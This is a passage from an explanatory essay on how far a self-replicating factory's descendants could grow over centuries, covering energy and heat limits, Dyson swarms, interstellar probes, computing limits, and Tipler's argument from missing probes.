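None of this would work on the seed once the engineers have left, because nobody would be there to enforce the wait. The engineers could write a 90-day delay into the seed's description, but a factory could lose the delay, just as it could lose a generation counter. That factory would improve sooner than the others, and if the improvements included faster copying, its descendants would eventually outnumber theirs.

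## What it could become over centuries

If nobody slowed or stopped the seed's descendants and their number doubled every year, there would be 2^300 factories after 300 years, a number with 91 digits. If each had a mass of 100 tons, like NASA's lunar factory, they would outweigh all the ordinary matter in the observable universe after about 160 years. Growth must therefore stop long before 300 years have passed, and how large the machines get depends on what stops it.

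### Counting the doublings

The number of doublings needed to get from a starting point to a target is log₂(target/start). People now use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025). About 173,000 terawatts of sunlight strike the Earth, roughly 8,700 times as much, so reaching that level would take 13 doublings. Reaching the Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 19 trillion times today's use, would take 44 doublings.

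One lunar factory starts much lower, with 1.7 megawatts from a solar roof 120 meters across. The table shows how long each step takes at three doubling times.

| Target | Starting point | Doublings | One month each | One year each | Ten years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight striking Earth | Today's world power use | 13 | 13 months | 13 years | 131 years |
| The Sun's whole output | Today's world power use | 44 | 3.7 years | 44 years | 441 years |
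| Today's world power use | One lunar factory | 23.5 | 2 years | 23.5 years | 235 years |
| The whole surface of the Moon | One lunar factory | 32 | 2.6 years | 32 years | 316 years |
| The mass of the Moon | One lunar factory | 59 | 4.9 years | 59 years | 594 years |

The growth calculations give a doubling time of about a year for present technology. If the whole world economy began doubling every year in January 2027, then in 2040 it would use as much power as all the sunlight striking Earth, and in 2071 as much as the Sun's whole output. A single factory doubling at the same rate would take 23.5 years longer to reach either level.

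Factories on the Moon would run out of room long before they ran out of rock. Once they covered the whole surface, their combined mass would be only about one 200-millionth of the Moon's, but the next doubling would need another Moon's worth of sunlit ground. To use the rest of the rock, the machines would have to take the Moon apart and spread the pieces out in space, where more sunlight could reach them.

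A seed factory that doubled every ten years would have about a billion descendants after three centuries. They would cover a third of the Moon and use about 90 times as much power as people do today. For its descendants to use the Sun's whole output within 300 years, a single factory would need a doubling time of less than about four and a half years.

### Waste heat on Earth

On Earth, heat would cause trouble before the machines used all the sunlight. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space, and it has to become hotter to radiate more. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, estimates the Earth's average temperature in kelvins as

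T = ((F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here F is the strength of sunlight, 1,360 watts per square meter, and α is the share of it that the Earth reflects, about 0.29. The waste heat, p, is divided by the area of the Earth's disk as seen from the Sun. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10^-8, and the 33 degrees roughly account for the greenhouse effect.

Today's 20 terawatts give a p of only 0.16, which barely warms the Earth. After seven doublings, waste heat would warm it by a little over 1°C, and after ten, by 10°C. Just before the fourteenth, the average temperature would reach the boiling point of water. With yearly doublings, the first degree of warming would take about seven years, and the oceans would boil about seven years later. The equation leaves out melting ice and other changes that would probably add to the warming.

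Murphy applies the same equation to human energy use, which has grown by about 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold per century. If that growth continued, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy does not expect this to happen, and uses the calculation to show that energy use cannot keep growing at its historical rate, whatever its source.

The energy source does matter for the seed, though. Nuclear power, or sunlight collected in space and beamed down, adds heat to the Earth. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Even if the machines absorbed all the sunlight that the Earth now reflects, the equation gives an average temperature of 38°C, compared with 15°C today. That would be a catastrophe, though it is far below boiling.

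### Taking Mercury apart

Machines that leave the Earth can collect far more sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to capture the Sun's output with a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The material comes from Mercury, which contains plenty of iron and is close to the Sun. Each round of the plan has four steps:

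1. Solar collectors supply power to Mercury. The first ones are a single square kilometer of panels on its surface.
2. A tenth of the power throws material into space, at a cost of about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
3. Factories turn half of the material into new collectors, mostly thin mirrors, and put them into orbit. This takes five years.
4. The new collectors send power back to Mercury, so the digging speeds up.

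Under these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. The process is this fast because one square kilometer of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun gathers enough energy in five years to launch the material for over 600 more. Over the whole project, the collecting area doubles about every seven months.

That is probably too fast, because only the collectors limit growth in the calculation. Mines, launchers and factories would also have to multiply, and in Binder's growth calculations most of the effort of copying an economy goes into such equipment and buildings. But the general conclusion still holds at a slower pace. The plan needs about 55 doublings, which would take 55 years at one per year.

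It may also be impossible to keep the collectors in a complete swarm from colliding. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on this problem. To catch light leaving the Sun in every direction, the collectors need differently tilted orbits, so they pass one another at speeds comparable to their orbital speed. Only a limited number of belts fit without crossing. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that the collectors would need careful coordination but don't consider it a major difficulty. A swarm that caught a tenth of the light would be only about three doublings short of the full output.

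The swarm would endanger people on Earth even if no machine ever landed there. At the plan's pace, the Earth would go from losing one percent of its sunlight to losing nearly all of it in about four years. The swarm would have to give off its waste heat, so the Earth might still receive a similar amount of energy as infrared radiation, but plants cannot live on infrared.

### Beyond one star

Once the machines are using all of the Sun's output, they have to travel to find more energy, and they cannot travel faster than light. Murphy points out that if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, it would require the output of every star in the galaxy 1,100 years after it required the whole output of the Sun. Light, however, takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

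If machines spread outward at a speed u, after a time t they can have reached a sphere of volume

V = (4π/3)(ut)³

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses this formula for a universe that is not expanding. The resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time, since stars are spread fairly evenly over distances of a few hundred light-years. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, puts their density near the Sun at about 0.004 per cubic light-year. After 300 years the sphere therefore contains

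(4π/3) × 300³ × 0.004 ≈ 450,000 stars

if the machines leave on the first day and travel at the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, they reach about 450. Most of these stars are dimmer than the Sun. Even if all of them were as bright, 450,000 stars would add only 19 doublings to the 44 that lead from today's power use to the Sun's output, and 450 stars would add nine.

Cubic growth also slows in percentage terms. Its growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after one century and 1 percent after three. By then, machines that had spread at the speed of light could increase their resources more slowly than people have increased their energy use in recent decades. This limit starts growing more slowly than a factory system that doubles every year after a little over four years. Light takes about that long to reach the nearest star, so exponential growth is confined to one solar system.

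Distance would also make the machines diverge. A message to a factory 100 light-years away would take 200 years to get a reply. Factories in the solar system could all receive a better furnace design within hours, but distant groups would have to improve mostly by themselves. After three centuries, the groups might have little in common.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg claim that a civilization with a Dyson swarm could send self-replicating probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. The swarm would launch the probes directly at their targets, and each probe would carry a rocket only for slowing down. On arrival, the probe would land on an asteroid, multiply, build a new swarm and send probes to the stars of that galaxy.

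| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch, using the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for losses in the swarm and the launchers, and for spare probes in case some hit dust. Faster probes reach more galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries the most distant ones out of reach before slower probes can arrive. The number of reachable galaxies is finite, so even cubic growth eventually ends.

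The six-hour figure depends on a very light payload: the part of the probe that copies itself has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg defend this mass by comparing the payload to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. But an acorn grows in soil and air that living things have been changing for billions of years, and it doesn't make computer chips. With a payload of 500 tons, their upper limit, the fission launch takes 938 years. With a payload as heavy as the NASA factory, it would take nearly 190 years, which is most of the time the thought experiment covers.

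In any case, after three centuries the fastest probes would be just under 300 light-years away, still deep inside the Milky Way.

### How much computing the energy could buy

The machines could also try to use energy more efficiently, but for many purposes there is little left to gain. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. Computing has much more room for improvement, though physics limits it too.

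In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at a temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that used the Sun's whole output could therefore erase at most

3.8 × 10^26 / (2.9 × 10^-21) ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second.

At a tenth of the temperature, a computer could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy, but each square meter of its surface would radiate only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so it would need 10,000 times the area to stay that cold. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle get around Landauer's limit.

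The other limits are on how much computing a given mass can do. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann used quantum theory to argue that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a similar limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Neither limit will ever constrain the machine, because it would run short of energy, or of ways to get rid of heat, long before it came near either one. A computer running at Lloyd's limit would turn all its mass into energy for computing and be as hot as a nuclear explosion. One kilogram at Bremermann's limit would process about 1,000 times as many bits per second as the Sun's entire output could power at Landauer's limit.

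Davidson and colleagues estimate how much the "effective compute" available for AI could still grow before it reached physical limits. Effective compute counts better software as additional computing power.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 times | 40 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's limit | 10^6 times | 20 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 10^5 times | 17 |
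| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | a further 10^9 times | 30 |
| Total | 10^32 times | 106 |

The software figure is the least certain. A factor of 10^5 comes from assuming that the first AI to match the best human experts will need that many times as much computing to train as a human brain uses to learn, so software could improve that much just by catching up with the brain. The remaining factor of 10^7 is a guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

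Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, growing by the full factor of 10^32 would take 32 years. Davidson and colleagues think it conceivable that growth could eventually reach one doubling a day, at which rate it would take three and a half months. Even at one doubling a year, the machine would reach the limit in 106 years. So unless the limits are much further away, the seed's descendants would spend most of the three centuries on something like the plateau that Ord expects at the end of the growth curve.

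The plateau itself is much harder to describe. In recent years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought a jump in ability as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that pattern held, a 10^32-fold increase would produce roughly 11 such jumps. Nobody knows what abilities would result, and the pattern may not hold over so large an increase.

### A century of progress in ten years

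The machines could make many inventions long before they reached any physical limit. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their reason is that total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while that of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the combined total will start to grow at close to the AI rate.

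To illustrate faster technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening within a single decade. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry mostly that people and their institutions would not speed up along with the technology.

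They also expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up the most, since researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

Slow experiments limit how much research can speed up. If every century of research includes ten years of waiting that nobody can shorten or overlap with other waiting, a century of progress takes at least ten years, even if the thinking takes no time. If the unavoidable waiting comes to 30 years, progress can be at most about three times as fast as now. A century of progress in a decade is plausible for software and mathematics, but for fields such as medicine it depends on how much of the waiting is unavoidable.

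Three centuries at ten times the present speed would bring 3,000 years' worth of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that the pace would last that long, and the limits on energy suggest that at least some kinds of progress would stop.

### What more resources would not buy

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power brings only a small gain in foresight. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times as precise then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the errors need only ten doublings to grow 1,000-fold. If the machine could turn the whole factor of 10^32 into more precise measurements, it would gain 106 doublings, or about seven months. The real gain would be much smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. In 1969 the meteorologist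 Edward Lorenz argued that this could limit detailed forecasts to two or three weeks, however good the measurements are.

The machine would not always need a forecast. For example, it would not have to predict the weather if its factory had a strong roof. But in dealing with people, markets or rival machines, it might have to act without knowing what would happen, as people do.

Some searches are also too large to finish by trying every possibility, however much energy is available. The radio chips that Sengupta's team designed by computer had 2^400 possible layouts on a small grid. With the Sun's whole output for 300 years, a room-temperature computer could erase about 2^190 bits. If it had to erase one bit to check each layout, it could check only about one in 2^210 of them. Even a machine the size of the solar system would need good theories, as people do, because it could not try everything.

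Experiments on distant things also take a fixed minimum time. Neighboring stars are about five light-years apart on average, according to Ellery's *The prospect of von Neumann probes*. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 50 years to reach the next star, and its report takes five more to come back. If each new design depended on the results of the last, the machine could complete only five trials in three centuries. It could send a thousand different designs at once, but it would have to launch them all before learning from any of them.

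### Tipler's argument from the missing probes

If a self-replicating machine can spread between the stars, one from somewhere else should perhaps have arrived already. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that the absence of visitors on Earth means there are no other civilizations in the galaxy, and in 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating probes. It goes roughly like this:

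1. A civilization somewhat more advanced than ours could build a self-replicating probe, and one probe would be enough to explore the whole galaxy cheaply.
2. The probes would fill the galaxy in a time much shorter than its age.
3. If such civilizations were common, at least one would have launched a probe long ago.
4. There are no probes in the solar system.
5. So there are no such civilizations in the galaxy.

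The second step is the most secure. Ellery calculates that if every probe builds two more and keeps going itself, 24 generations produce 424 billion probes, more than there are stars in the galaxy. Travel takes most of the time. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years, and Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, point out that a traveler could have done this 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

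In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler that the probes would be far too dangerous to build. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts their calculation that the descendants of one probe, multiplying exponentially, could turn the entire mass of the galaxy into copies within two million years. They argued that any species clever enough to build such a probe would understand this and decide against it.

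This reply has an obvious weakness, because it requires every civilization to make the same wise decision, while Tipler's argument requires only one exception. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, also thinks the danger is exaggerated. Exploring the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Engineers who planned ahead should be able to do better than evolution did.

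That comparison assumes that a probe copies itself at least as reliably as a human cell, which nobody has shown. It also covers only accidental changes, but Wiley wants the probes to be more intelligent than people, and such probes might deliberately redesign themselves. Sagan and Newman's fear is therefore more reasonable than Wiley allows, even if it cannot explain why the probes are missing.

Other explanations accept that civilizations build probes but propose that the probes fail. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that parts of limited accuracy make slightly worse parts, until the errors grow out of control and the line dies out. Each civilization would then have probes only in a small sphere around it. Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as necessary. This is convincing for the description, because at one error in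 10^15 bits, a line of 24 copies of the NASA factory's description has less than a one percent chance of containing any error. It is less convincing for the hardware, since a worn lathe makes inaccurate parts even from a perfect description. But a machine could check its tools against something that never wears, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom.

Some probes might also mutate into predators, which could stop the expansion by eating the others. Wiley answers that predators would have trouble catching prey that always moves outward at top speed, and Kipping cites simulations by Duncan Forgan in which predators do little to reduce the number of probes.

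Kipping extends the argument to the whole universe with a model that uses only three quantities: how often probes arise in a galaxy, how fast they spread, and when the first could appear. If probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million ever produced them. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. So either aggressive, successful probes are extraordinarily rare or impossible, or we live in a region they haven't reached.

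If the probes destroy every place where life could develop, observers will always find themselves in a gap the probes have not reached, so living in one would be less of a coincidence than it sounds. As Kipping acknowledges, our existence is therefore weak evidence about how common the probes are.

Tipler's first and third steps depend on what civilizations want. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he assumes that an intelligent species will inevitably expand off its planet and never stop. That may be true of some species, but humans are the only known example, so there is no way to check.

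### Searching for probes

Astronomers can test the fourth step, that there are no probes in the solar system. Vidal and colleagues call Tipler's conclusion flawed because people have barely begun to search systematically. Nobody has found a probe, but the searches so far leave plenty of places where one could be.

Erosion and moving continents would probably have destroyed any artifact on Earth more than about four million years old. Traces last much longer on the Moon, and Ellery notes that a NASA orbiter has mapped it at a resolution of half a meter without finding anything artificial. Its underground caves remain unexplored. The asteroid belt contains about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids, and astronomers would need images with a resolution of ten centimeters to see a person-sized object on one of them. An industry like the Mercury project would be easier to notice. Astronomers have searched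 for the infrared glow of Dyson swarms around other stars and found none.

*A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (Villarroel, Watters and colleagues, 2025) describes four cheap ways to look for probes near the Earth. One is to look for flashes of sunlight from shiny objects in photographs of the sky taken before 1957, when there were no human satellites. Another is to look inside the Earth's shadow, where ordinary satellites and debris are dark because no sunlight reaches them. Anything bright there must be producing its own light.

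Astronomers also search objects that arrive from other stars for signs of technology. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) argues that this is reasonable because several human spacecraft, including the Voyagers, are already leaving the solar system. When 3I/ATLAS passed through in 2025, astronomers used the Allen Telescope Array in California to listen for radio signals from it (*A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, 2025).

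A self-replicating probe should also have left signs of industry, because it has to mine and refine materials to copy itself. Ellery thinks that mining on asteroids would be hard to tell from natural processes, since a machine that aims for high closure recycles nearly everything. The Moon is a more promising place to look, because a probe could have built nuclear reactors there from local materials, and they would have left unusual proportions of elements such as thorium, neodymium and barium in the soil.

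The absence of probes is weak evidence about the seed, because it could mean that such machines always fail or, equally, that nobody else has existed to build one. People would learn much more from finding a single probe, because it would prove that a machine can copy itself far from the industry that made it.
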